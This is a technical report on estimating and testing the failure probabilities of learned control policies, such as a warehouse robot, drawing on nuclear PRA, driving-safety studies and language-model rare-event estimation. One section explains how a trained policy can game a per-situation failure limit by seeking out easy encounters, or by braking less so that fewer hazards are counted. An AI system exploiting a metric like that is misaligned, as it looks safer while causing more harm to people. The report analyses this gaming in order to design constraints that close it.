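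Lu and Yi's second algorithm learns from whole episodes and checks the finished policy on new ones. In the artificial task, the limit was 0.13 and the training target was 0.123, to leave room for error. After 168 million training episodes, one policy had a violation rate of 0.1262 on 602,267 new episodes. Adding a margin of 0.00175 gave an upper bound of 0.1279, so the algorithm accepted the policy. A policy with an estimated rate of 0.129 would have been unresolved, even though it might well have been safe.

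A designer could adapt the certificate to a class of situations, such as those in which the sensors have just failed. The certificate contains a failure probability for every state, so averaging over the states in that class, instead of over the usual starting states, would give an upper bound for the class. The battery problem has only 176 states, and each action can lead to only a few others, but a robot that steers by camera has far too many states for such a table. The check on new episodes would still work for that robot, since it needs only a record of which episodes failed.

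### Limits that no policy can meet

Some limits cannot be met. For example, a robot may be limited to hitting somebody in 1 of every 100 sensor failures when it cannot avoid doing so in 2 of every 100. The training algorithm does not check whether a limit can be met. The failure rate for that class stays at least twice its limit, so the class's multiplier rises at every update. Eventually the penalty outweighs everything else, and the policy sacrifices deliveries and safety in the other classes for tiny improvements after sensor failures. Capping the multiplier prevents this damage but leaves the limit unmet. The guarantees of Li and colleagues and of *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* also do not apply, because both require a policy that stays strictly below every limit.

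One response is to identify the hopeless states and treat them differently. Xiong and colleagues identify them by working backwards from the unsafe states. A state is "potentially unsafe" if every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. When their program classifies a state as potentially unsafe, it ignores safety and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This would be a bad rule for the warehouse robot, which should still choose an action with a 2 percent chance of hitting somebody over one with a 50 percent chance. Also, almost every state in a real warehouse carries some small risk whatever the robot does, so nearly all would count as potentially unsafe.

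*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) has a more suitable rule. The constraint applies wherever some policy can satisfy it at every later step, and elsewhere the policy tries to minimize future violations. The robot would therefore brake hard even when it cannot avoid the collision. *FAITH* (2026) also separates starting states that some policy can keep safe indefinitely from those that none can, but it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a state is either survivable or not. A conditional limit needs a finer distinction, because a class with an unavoidable 2 percent failure rate can meet a 5 percent limit but not a 1 percent limit.

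To estimate the lowest achievable failure rate for one class, the designer can train a separate policy on it only to avoid collisions. If that policy fails in 2 cases out of 100, the true minimum is at most that, although a better algorithm might do better. Sometimes physics shows that a collision is unavoidable. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop. If somebody steps out from a blind corner half a metre ahead and the robot has no room to swerve, no policy can prevent a collision from that moment. But a policy that had slowed down enough before the corner would have avoided it. A class can therefore seem to have a high minimum failure rate only because its episodes start too late for the robot to slow down.

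### Where the limits come from

None of these training studies derives its limits from how often each situation arises. The researchers chose the limits of 0.15 and 0.13 in Lu and Yi's experiments, and of 0.1 and 0.05 for the humanoid and the drone. The driving studies that start from scenario rates, such as BMW's, apply the resulting limits to systems with fixed emergency rules.

The algorithms allow a designer to use F_z / λ_z as the threshold for each class, but such limits would be much stricter than any in the experiments. The lowest experimental limit, 0.05 for the drone, is five times the warehouse robot's limit after a sensor failure and 10,000 times its limit when somebody steps out.

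## Can a policy's conditional failure probability be estimated as a reactor's is?

Training a policy under a limit does not show that the finished policy meets the limit. Someone still has to estimate how often the policy fails in each class of situation. Nuclear analysts make the equivalent estimate for a reactor from fault trees and component records, a method that depends on having parts that break often enough for analysts to count their failures.

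A learned policy is usually a single neural network whose behavior depends on many numerical weights. No weight has a failure rate, and an analyst cannot look up a weight's record in other robots the way one can look up the record of a common type of generator. Testers therefore usually run the whole policy many times and count the failures. Werling and colleagues call the extreme version of this the "approval trap", in which a company that builds a car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving it would need a large fleet and many years.

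### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the policy fails with probability p in each test of one situation class, and the tests are independent. The probability of n tests in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

when p is small. The right-hand side equals 0.05 when np is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), so the dividing line is

p ≈ 3 / n

If p were larger than 3/n, the chance of n tests without a failure would be less than 5 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is below 3/n. The true value may be far lower.

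The table applies this rule to the warehouse robot. The last column shows how long one robot would have to operate normally to encounter that many situations.

| Situation class | Conditional limit | Tests needed, all without a failure | Arrivals per robot-year | Robot-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps into path | 5 in a million | 600,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Load shifts while braking | 4 in 10,000 | 7,500 | 10 | 750 |
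| Sensors fail near a person | 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.1 | 3,000 |

Even with 100 robots, the owner would wait 30 years for 300 sensor failures, and a policy exactly at its limit would hit about three people in that time. The tester therefore has to stage the failures by switching off the sensors in front of a dummy. Staging reverses the order of difficulty of the three classes. A team could stage 300 sensor failures in a few days, but 600,000 cases of somebody stepping out would take 417 days nonstop at one a minute, so realistically only a simulator can supply that many.

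The owner could check the total target with less operating time. If the robots ran for 300 robot-years without a collision, the owner could be 95 percent confident that the total is below 0.01 a year. But those 300 robot-years would include only about 30 sensor failures, enough to show that the policy fails in fewer than 1 in 10 of them but not that it meets the limit of 1 in 100.

A policy also has to be much better than its limit to be likely to pass. One that fails half as often as its limit allows has a 22 percent chance of finishing the tests without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance. The tester can plan to allow one failure, which raises the number of sensor tests from 300 to about 475, but has to decide this before testing starts. If the tester makes a separate statement at 95 percent confidence for each of three classes, the confidence that all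 three are true may be as low as 85 percent. To have 95 percent confidence in all of them, the tester should replace the 3 in the rule with about 4.1.

Nuclear regulators set targets that are just as hard to test. According to a report by STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, national requirements say the probability that a reactor fails to shut down on demand must be below 1 in 100,000 "with a good confidence". If that means 95 percent, showing it by testing would take 300,000 shutdowns without a failure.

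### Testing the parts separately

Far fewer tests are enough if the design has separate parts that engineers can test individually. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. For each sensor, Werling and colleagues use the estimate

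(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which is the average that results from treating every failure probability as equally likely before the test. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss, and if they miss independently the probability of this is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011

The last term corrects for triple-counting the case in which all three miss. The result is about 1.1 failures in 100,000 encounters. Getting the same estimate by testing the whole braking system would take roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure, about 100 times as many. Both methods give an average estimate rather than a 95 percent bound, which would take about 270,000 whole-system tests.

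The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each sensor misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000, but all the misses happen in the tenth of encounters with heavy rain, where each sensor misses 2 in 100. Treating the misses as independent gives a failure probability of 1.2 in 100,000. The failure probability in heavy rain is 0.0012, so the true overall figure is 0.1 × 0.0012, or 12 in 100,000, ten times higher. Engineers who suspect that rain causes the misses can correct the error by estimating the probabilities for wet and dry weather separately.

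Analysts cannot split the data by a cause they have not noticed. If some unknown condition blinded all three sensors in 1 encounter out of 10,000, the failure probability would rise to about 11 in 100,000, and the condition would have a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 encounters. Ruling out a shared cause as rare as 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 failure-free tests, and testing the parts was meant to avoid the need for so many. Standard models of dependent failures exist, but Werling and colleagues say their parameters are hard to estimate from so few failures.

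The same problem arises if the designer gives the warehouse robot a simple emergency stop that is independent of the learned policy. Suppose the policy fails in 5 out of 10,000 cases when somebody steps out, and the stop fails in 1 out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 5 out of a million cases, which is the limit. By the 3/n rule, about 6,000 tests of the policy and 300 of the stop would support these figures, compared with 600,000 tests of the whole robot. But the stop has to work when the policy fails, probably in the hardest cases, such as those with poor light or an unusual posture. Collecting 300 such cases would take 300 / 0.0005 = 600,000 encounters. Testing the stop with the policy switched off is much quicker, but it doesn't reproduce whatever made the policy fail.

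### How nuclear analysts test software

Nuclear analysts already face this difficulty with digital control systems. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (2017), Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues explain that software defects are present from the start, whereas a pump wears out. A defect causes a failure when particular conditions trigger it, so the randomness comes from the conditions. The same shutdown system may therefore have a different failure probability after a broken coolant pipe than after a steam generator tube rupture, because the two accidents exercise different parts of its program. A learned policy behaves in much the same way, so its failure probability needs a separate estimate for each class of initiating event.

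Chu and colleagues tested a control system for an experimental cooling loop at Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. One of its jobs is to shut down the reactor when conditions in the loop could speed up the chain reaction. They took the test cases from the plant's own PRA:

1. They listed the 200 most frequent combinations of equipment failures that could create such conditions. These account for about 99 percent of the total frequency.
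2. They drew 10,000 cases from the list in proportion to frequency and varied the physical details. A closing valve, for example, might take anything from 15 to 45 seconds.
3. They simulated the temperatures, pressures and flows in each case, and fed them as electrical signals to a copy of the real control system.
4. They checked whether the system called for a shutdown within about half a second of the moment when it should have.

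They judged that the system never failed. Assuming at the start that every failure probability was equally likely, they estimated a mean of 1 in 10,000, which matches the system's reliability goal. The 3/n rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3 in 10,000, so the tests did not show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets its goal. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption, since the Jeffreys prior, which Idaho's analysts use for equipment, would have halved the mean.

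The result depends even more on what counts as a failure. In the final run, 45 shutdown signals came late and 16 came early. Chu and colleagues traced these to small inaccuracies in the modules that convert the electrical signals, and did not count them as software failures. Counting the late signals would have raised the estimate to 4.6 in 1,000. An earlier run contained one apparent failure to shut down, which they could not reproduce in 100 attempts and attributed to the test equipment. Language-model testers also have to choose what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper, gives results under three definitions, the strictest of which counts only harmful answers.

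Drawing cases in proportion to frequency also concentrates the tests on a few combinations. Three of the 200 combinations account for 86 percent of the frequency, so about 8,600 of the 10,000 tests covered those three. This is a correct way to estimate the average over the class, but it could easily miss a defect that appears only in rare combinations.

Operating records cannot yet replace such tests. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) searched 1,580 event reports from US plants for 2016 to 2023 and found 43 that involved digital control systems, 20 of them related to software. In a broader industry database, 61 percent of the software-related failures had no known cause. The records often omit how many times a device had to work, so analysts cannot calculate a failure rate from them as they do for generators.

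Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, propose judging each prediction made by a control system's learned component by how closely it resembles the training data. They tested this on a neural network that predicts the peak fuel temperature in a simulated reactor losing coolant flow. A separate program rejects any prediction with too few similar training examples, and the plant can then use another method.

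In the example accidents Shorthill and colleagues examined, the program accepted no prediction that was wrong by more than 10°C, but in one accident that ran hotter than the training data, it rejected 92 percent of the correct predictions. The similarity score is more useful for keeping a network within the conditions for which there is evidence than for estimating a failure probability, because it has not been tested as one and they chose the cut-off arbitrarily. Applying it to a robot that steers by camera would be harder, because a small numerical difference between two images can matter a great deal or not at all.

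### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have developed ways to estimate language-model failure rates that are too low to measure by counting failures. These methods are urgently needed because, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so many people use the models that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to each request, because a single refusal is weak evidence of safety if the model would answer harmfully one time in 1,000. They often calculate this probability from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. The highest probability among the requests rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues transform the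 probabilities so that the extreme values fall roughly on a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest in the test, and extend it to a larger number of requests.

From 900 requests for help with dangerous substances, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Over all their combinations of models and sample sizes, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A developer can use a forecast this rough as a warning of trouble, but not to show that a policy meets a limit of 5 in a million rather than 50 in a million. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones.

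Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the failure common and then calculate back to its actual rate. In one example, they trained a language model further to stop it writing a particular insecure line of code. Two thousand attempts typically produced no insecure line, which does not show how low the failure rate is. To find the rate, they used the difference between the original and retrained models' word probabilities to reverse the effect of the extra training, then continued in the same direction past the original model until 124 of 1,024 attempts failed.

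The word probabilities in those 124 failures also show how quickly the failure becomes rarer with each step back towards the retrained model. If P* is the failure rate in the altered model, s is the slope and k is the number of steps between the two models, the estimate is

P = P* × e^(−s × k)

In this example k was 5.5, so an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of e^(1.1), or 3. Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. The method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, using about 1,000 attempts that a person or program had to classify as failures or successes. It requires access to both models' full probabilities, and the failure must become common when the training is reversed.

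A designer could try the same thing with a robot's policy before and after safety training, if both versions assign probabilities to actions. But a collision also depends on physics and on what people do. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the failure rate for a specified prompt, as does *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), but a situation class contains many starting points, so the designer would have to use a representative sample of them.

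Another approach is closer to an event tree. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) includes a method that writes a rare probability as a product of larger conditional ones, each the chance of reaching the next level of danger. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues similarly pause unfinished answers and shift computation to those that seem most likely to end in the failure.

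For the warehouse robot, the levels could be distances from the person. Suppose that, when somebody steps out, the robot comes within 1 metre in 1 case out of 100. From there it comes within 20 centimetres in 1 out of 100, and from there it hits the person in 1 out of 20. The probability of a collision when somebody steps out is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in a million. The designer could run 10,000 simulations at each stage, restarting each time from cases that had reached the previous level, and expect at least 100 of them to reach the next. Direct simulation would need about 20 million runs to record 100 collisions.

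These stages are levels of danger rather than parts, so the designer doesn't need to know how the network works internally. But the simulator has to restart from a saved moment, and the runs have to vary after the restart. The method is also unreliable if most collisions start from cases that look safe until the last moment, because few of the restarts would include them.

### What makes an estimate invalid

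An estimate applies to one version of the policy. If a plant replaces a generator with another of the same type, the failure record for that type still applies. When a designer retrains a policy, even to fix a single fault, all the weights may change, and the earlier tests no longer bound the failure probability in any class. The tester then has to run all 600,000, 7,500 and 300 tests again.

BMW's engineers can avoid some of this work for perception by recording sensor data from staged encounters and running each new software version on the recordings. This works because detecting an obstacle does not change what the sensors record. A policy's actions do change it. If a new version brakes earlier, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have recorded, so testing a policy requires new runs or a simulator.

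Repeated retraining also weakens the test. A policy that fails just over 1 time in 100 has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 sensor tests. If the designer trains 20 such versions and tests each on 300 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. Reusing the same cases is worse, because the designer can fit the policy to them. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to validation data so that it cannot influence the design even indirectly.

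Simulated tests bound the failure probability only in the simulator. Suppose the real warehouse floor is wet in 1 of every 1,000 cases when somebody steps out, the simulated floor is always dry, and the policy fails on wet floor 1 time in 10. The real failure probability is then at least 1 in 10,000, 20 times the limit, and no number of simulated tests would reveal it. Staged tests with a real robot can detect such errors, but 3,000 of them without a failure would only show that the probability is below 1 in 1,000. Chu and colleagues list similar doubts about their own tests, including whether the PRA accurately describes the demands on the system and whether the simulation of the loop is realistic.

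An estimate also becomes invalid when the mix of cases changes, as it did when the owner rearranged the shelves and blind-corner cases became more common. If 1 percent of the 600,000 tests are at blind corners, those 6,000 tests show only that the failure probability there is below 1 in 2,000. Once corners make up 10 percent of cases, the failure probability for the whole class could be as high as about 5 in 100,000 on the old evidence, which is ten times the limit. A tester who expects such changes should run a much larger share of the tests at corners than their natural share of cases.

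### Many copies of one policy

The expected number of collisions among 100 robots with the same policy is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year. As with clustered events, links between the robots' failures don't change this average, but they change how the collisions are distributed. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more collisions in a year is about 1 in 9 million. Suppose instead that the policy fails only under some shared condition, such as a new type of lamp, which occurs once in 100 years on average and makes all 100 robots hit somebody. The expected number is still one a year, but each year has a 1 percent chance of 100 collisions at once.

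Nuclear analysts have begun to calculate this effect for reactors that share a site. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, studied a site with two nearly identical reactors. Each has a core damage frequency of 12.5 in 100,000 per year, and the frequency of accidents that damage both cores is 1.3 in 100,000, about a tenth of that. If the accidents were unrelated, the chance of both happening in the same year would be about 1.6 in 100 million. Earthquakes account for 53 percent of the frequency of damage to both cores, the loss of a cooling-water system for 25 percent, and the loss of outside power for 14 percent. In the strongest earthquakes, the analysts assume that if one core is damaged, the other is too.

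The expected number of damaged cores at the site is 25 per 100,000 years, with or without these links. Because some cores are damaged in pairs, the site has slightly fewer accidents, about 23.7 per 100,000 years, but some of them are much worse.

Cooper and Kuritzky had little data on failures that affect both reactors, so they used cautious general figures. For most equipment failures with a shared cause, they assumed a 20 percent chance that the failure would also affect the second reactor. Failures of two robots with the same policy could be more closely linked. If the policy always chooses the same action for the same input, two robots that receive identical inputs will make the same mistake. In practice their inputs differ, so how closely their failures are linked depends on how many small variations of a situation trigger the fault.

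Running the same policy on every robot makes evidence easier to collect, since every robot's record counts towards the same estimate, whereas a nuclear analyst has to combine records from plants that differ. But if the estimate is ten times too low, it is too low for every robot. An owner can limit the damage by installing a new version on ten of 100 robots first, so that if a shared condition triggers a fault before the rest are updated, it affects only those ten.

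## What if the policy changes how often dangerous situations arise?

To predict how many accidents a policy will cause, a tester needs to know how often each class of situation arises, as well as how often the policy fails in it. The warehouse calculation assumed that these arrival rates depend only on the warehouse, but a robot that drives faster or takes a busier aisle will meet more dangerous situations in the same building.

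Let λ_z(π) be the arrival rate of class z when the policy π is driving. The expected number of collisions per year is then

F(π) = λ₁(π) × p₁(π) + λ₂(π) × p₂(π) + … + λₙ(π) × pₙ(π)

The sum still holds, because it does not require the frequency and the conditional failure probability to be independent. But the designer can no longer treat the frequency as set by the environment and judge the policy only on its conditional failure probability. The conditional limit F_z / λ_z also goes out of date as soon as retraining changes λ_z.

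### How driving style changes the arrival rates

Suppose retraining makes the warehouse robot faster. People now step into its path 1,200 times a year instead of 1,000, because it reaches them before they notice it. The robot hits them in 8 out of a million of these cases instead of 5. Collisions in this class rise from 0.005 to 0.0096 a year. A designer who measured the new failure probability but kept the old arrival rate would predict only 0.008.

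The policy can even affect the frequency of events that seem to depend only on hardware. If the sensors fail once a year and the robot spends a tenth of its time near people, sensor failures near a person occur 0.1 times a year. A policy that spends a fifth of its time near people doubles that rate with the same sensors.

Cautious driving can also make a danger more frequent. Werling and colleagues estimated how often a tree would fall between a car and the vehicle ahead, based on the time gap the car keeps. A policy that kept twice the distance would double the rate, from 6 to 12 per billion hours. The longer gap would still almost certainly make the car safer overall, because it leaves more room to brake for everything else, but more drivers would probably cut in.

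In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues argue that exposure to a scenario class must depend on the system driving. They are objecting to *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, in which de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) calculated the risk of each scenario class from how often it arises, how well those involved can avoid the harm and how severe the harm is. The frequencies came from experienced human drivers on a set route, and the other two factors came from simulation. The calculation therefore multiplies a human's arrival rates by a machine's failure probabilities, so the result may not be right for either driver.

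BMW's limits have the same weakness. The limit of one failure in 2 million for the blocked lane assumes that the scenario arises once in 50 hours, a figure from vehicle fleet data. If a learned policy took over ordinary driving and met blocked lanes twice as often, the emergency rules would have to fail half as often per encounter to stay within the same budget.

Testers can measure the arrival rates again for each new policy. For common situations, this takes little driving. At 1,000 arrivals a year, one robot-year of driving gives the rate to within about 6 percent. For sensor failures near a person, testers would have to measure separately how often the sensors fail, using maintenance records, and how much time the new policy spends near people.

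### Why a lower failure probability can mean more accidents

Suppose a robot has 100 risky encounters with people a year and fails in 1 of every 1,000, so it causes 0.1 violations a year. The designer compares it with two retrained versions. The first takes a route that adds 900 easy encounters a year, fails in 1 of every 10,000 of these, and handles the original 100 as before. The second keeps away from people and has only 10 encounters a year, but these are hard ones it could not avoid, and it fails in 2 of every 1,000.

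| Policy | Encounters per year | Average failure probability | Violations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Adds easy encounters | 1,000 | 0.19 in 1,000 | 0.19 |
| Avoids most encounters | 10 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.02 |

Adding the easy encounters cuts the average failure probability to about a fifth but nearly doubles the number of violations. Avoiding encounters doubles the average failure probability but cuts violations by four fifths. A designer who ranked the policies by conditional failure probability would therefore put the one with the most violations first and the one with the fewest last.

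Training under a conditional limit could push a policy towards the easy encounters. The limit p_z ≤ L_z means that violations divided by situations must not exceed L_z, which is the same as

E[V_z] − L_z × E[N_z] ≤ 0

where V_z is the number of violations in class z and N_z the number of situations. Every additional situation therefore adds L_z to the number of violations the policy may cause. With a limit of one in 1,000, the 900 easy encounters add 0.9 to the allowance and use up only 0.09. A policy that cannot meet the limit in hard encounters could meet it by collecting easy ones, much as a motorist can lower her accidents per mile by adding motorway miles. Training would favor this whenever a detour costs less reward than handling the hard encounters better.

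The designer should therefore constrain the product, which is the expected number of violations in each class:

λ_z(π) × p_z(π) = E[V_z] ≤ F_z

With F_z at 0.1 a year, the policy that adds encounters fails and the one that avoids them passes. This constraint is also simpler to write for reinforcement learning than a conditional limit. Each violation in class z counts as 1, and the budget per run is F_z divided by the number of delivery runs in a year. For people stepping into the robot's path, it is 0.005 / 20,000, or 2.5 violations in 10 million runs. The budget doesn't depend on the arrival rate, so the policy can meet it by avoiding the situation, handling it better, or both. Avoidance may be the only option in a class where no policy can meet the conditional limit.

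The budget has to cover ordinary runs from their beginning. In the training scheme that starts a third of all episodes in each class, the designer decides how often each danger arises, so the policy gains nothing by preventing it. Those episodes are still useful for practice and for estimating p_z, but the designer needs ordinary runs of the same policy to measure λ_z(π). The designer must also check that the staged situations resemble the ones the policy gets into. For example, tests of a robot that has learned to slow down at corners should not start it at full speed.

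The budget's unit also matters, because a yearly budget lets the robot meet its target by making half as many deliveries. If the owner then buys a second robot to do the remaining work, the two robots together could have as many encounters as the first one had before. A budget per delivery removes this loophole.

A separate budget for each class also keeps the policy from shifting danger from one class to another unnoticed. If the robot avoids the busy main aisle by driving through the cold store, it has fewer collisions in the aisle but may have more in the cold store. The budget for sensor failures, which happen only in the cold store, would then start to constrain the policy.

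### Slowing down to meet a target

Some driving researchers deliberately use the policy's influence over its own risk. In precautionary safety, the developer changes how the car drives until its accident rate meets a risk norm, as in the pedestrian calculation that ruled out 60 km/h on certain urban roads.

In that calculation, the arrival rate depends on the road, and slowing down affects only the probability of an impact. The car can still change the arrival rate by choosing a different route. Krook and colleagues assume that a pedestrian appears in the car's path every 100 hours on 30 km/h urban roads and every 10,000 hours on 70 km/h ones. A car that takes the slower streets as a short cut therefore meets 100 times as many pedestrians per hour. For impacts at 10–20 km/h, the permitted probability per encounter falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. The norm still works because the developer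 recalculates the limit for each type of road. A single limit based on an average over all roads would be wrong for any car whose mix of roads differed from the average.

Whether slowing down changes the arrival rate or the failure probability depends partly on how the analyst defines a dangerous situation. Suppose a warehouse robot brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s but only 0.25 metres from 1 m/s, and people step out at random points along an aisle at a steady rate. If a dangerous situation means someone stepping out within 5 metres of the robot, slowing from 2 m/s to 1 m/s leaves the hourly arrival rate the same and lowers the failure probability. If it means someone stepping out too close for the robot to stop, slowing down cuts the hourly arrival rate to a quarter and leaves the failure probability about as high as before. The number of collisions is the same under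 either definition, but the slower robot would do better against a limit on the failure probability only under the 5-metre definition.

The slower robot also spends twice as long in the aisle on each delivery, so although a quarter as many people per hour step out too close for it to stop, the number per delivery only halves.

Slowing down for one danger can create another. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues simulate a car at risk of hitting a jaywalking pedestrian and of being rear-ended. Braking hard reduces the risk to the pedestrian but increases the risk from behind. If the designer lists pedestrians and following vehicles as separate classes of dangerous situation, braking for a pedestrian creates situations in the following-vehicle class. The framework derives constraints on the car's driving from limits on accident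 and injury rates, taking into account the car's abilities, the conditions and how other road users tend to behave. These constraints can change with the situation.

Developers can also keep a system out of dangerous situations. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a traffic-jam system hands control back to the driver in rain, before construction sites and when the jam clears. After release, the company can temporarily switch the system off on stretches of road where monitoring shows a higher risk than expected. Werling and colleagues write that changing the product to make a scenario rarer or less harmful usually has the largest effect on risk. Rules about when the system may operate are easier to check than learned avoidance, because an engineer can read them and confirm that the car obeys them.

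A learned policy may make the decision that raises the risk long before the accident. Krook and colleagues describe a car that decides to pass a pedestrian standing too close to the road. The mistake shows only if the pedestrian steps out, and by then the car can no longer stop. As with the blind corner in the warehouse, a test has to start early enough to include that decision.

### Policies that are safe because they stay away

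A policy can meet a limit on the expected number of violations while handling danger badly, as long as it rarely encounters danger. The robot with 10 hard encounters a year causes 0.02 expected violations a year. At a site where it could not avoid 100 such encounters a year, it would cause 0.2, twice the limit.

Evidence on learned driving policies suggests that this is a real concern. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released policies that plan a car's path from camera images. They took recorded street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, edited her out of the image, and compared the path each policy planned for the next 2.5 seconds with and without her. They chose the scenes and the starting speeds, so no policy could benefit from having avoided those scenes.

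The table shows how far each policy typically planned to drive relative to the human driver in the recording. The last two columns show how often the planned path hit the pedestrian at a starting speed of 8 metres per second, depending on whether the policy could see her.

| Policy | Planned distance relative to human | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian edited out |
|---|---|---|---|
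| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

Seeing the pedestrian changed the collision rate by less than 4 percentage points for every policy, and two policies collided more often when she was visible. In a second set of scenes, Yang and colleagues examined 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of her. Seeing her moved the path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9 percent).

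They conclude that collisions depend on how far a policy plans to drive, and that DiffusionDrive and LTF are safe because they plan short paths. Retraining either one to drive at a normal pace would probably remove that protection. The relationship is loose, though. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 planned similar distances, but AutoVLA's paths hit the pedestrian almost three times as often. The test also used only one plan from each scene, whereas a real car replans repeatedly as it approaches, so the percentages are not failure probabilities for driving on a road.

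The method suggests a second check alongside the limit on expected violations. The tester can give every policy the same fixed set of situations and cap the failure probability on that set. Extra easy encounters then cannot improve a policy's result, and a policy that usually avoids these situations is still tested on how it handles them. The cap can be looser than F_z / λ_z, since the limit on expected violations already controls the accident rate in normal use. The cap is meant to limit the damage if the arrival rate rises.

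### Reactor trips as a measure of plant performance

Nuclear plants also cause some of their own initiating events, rather than only responding to events from outside. The most common initiating event is an ordinary reactor trip, which Idaho's engineers call a general transient. The category includes turbine trips, manual trips by the operators and spurious trips. Many of these start with the plant's own equipment or staff.

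Johnson and Ma counted 1,971 general transients at pressurized-water reactors over about 2,077 reactor-critical-years from 1988 to 2022, an average of 0.95 a year. The rate fell from 3.15 a year in 1988 to 0.37 in 2022, and they represent current conditions with a baseline of 0.43, based on 2016 to 2020. Using the average for the whole record would overstate this baseline by a factor of 2.2.

Losses of outside power did not fall in the same way. There were 91 from 1988 to 2022, or 0.029 per reactor-critical-year. That matches the baseline for 2009 to 2020, although the rate has dropped since 2013. Severe weather and the regional grid caused about half of the recent losses during operation, and an operator can do little about either. Trips depend much more on how well people maintain and run the plant, which probably explains most of the difference.

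Johnson and Ma treat initiating event rates as signs of plant performance, and US regulators hold operators responsible for them. The NRC (2019) bases its oversight partly on an operator's ability to limit the frequency of initiating events, and partly on whether the systems that respond to them are available, reliable and capable. These correspond to the two factors in each term of the core damage sum. The NRC also tracks unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of critical operation, roughly what a typical plant runs in a year. It responds more strongly as a plant's rate passes successive thresholds, the last of which marks unacceptable performance. The baseline of 0.43 general transients per reactor-critical-year equals about 0.34 per 7,000 hours.

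Results can improve because initiating events become rarer, even when the response to them has not improved. In the NRC's analysis of accident precursors from 2014 to 2023, precursors that began with an initiating event became significantly less common. Precursors involving only faulty equipment, with no initiating event, showed no significant trend. Neither did the most serious precursors, those with a conditional core damage probability of at least 1 in 10,000, though these are so few that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Someone who looked only at the falling total might wrongly conclude that safety systems had become more reliable.

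Such an indicator can also discourage the right response. A manual trip is often the safe choice, and an operator who worries about the count might hesitate to order one. Similarly, if every hard stop by a learned policy were counted as a dangerous situation and penalized, the policy could lower its apparent arrival rate by braking less. Popov and colleagues counted braking of at least 2 m/s² as a sign of a hazard in their recordings of human drivers. That may be reasonable for drivers who don't know about the rule, but it would be a poor way to measure the arrival rate for a policy trained to reduce that rate. The designer should define situations by what happens around the robot, such as a person entering the aisle within 5 metres, so that the policy's reaction does not affect the count.

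### A policy that is always in control

An emergency generator stands idle until the plant loses power, so it makes sense to ask how often it fails when needed. A learned policy acts many times a second, and any of those actions could start an accident even when nothing unusual has happened. For example, a robot might swerve into somebody walking beside it.

Werling and colleagues use two formulas because of this difference. In discrete mode, a short-lived event such as the blocked lane calls for a reaction from the car, and the formula is the one that gave the limit of one failure in 2 million. In continuous mode, the car handles a situation over a longer period and its own failure directly creates the danger. A share of time then replaces the scenario rate, and a failure rate per hour replaces the probability of hazardous behavior:

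injuries per hour = (share of time × hazardous behaviors per hour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

| | Discrete mode | Continuous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A slower vehicle cuts in and the car reacts late | The car follows a truck and brakes too little, or accelerates |
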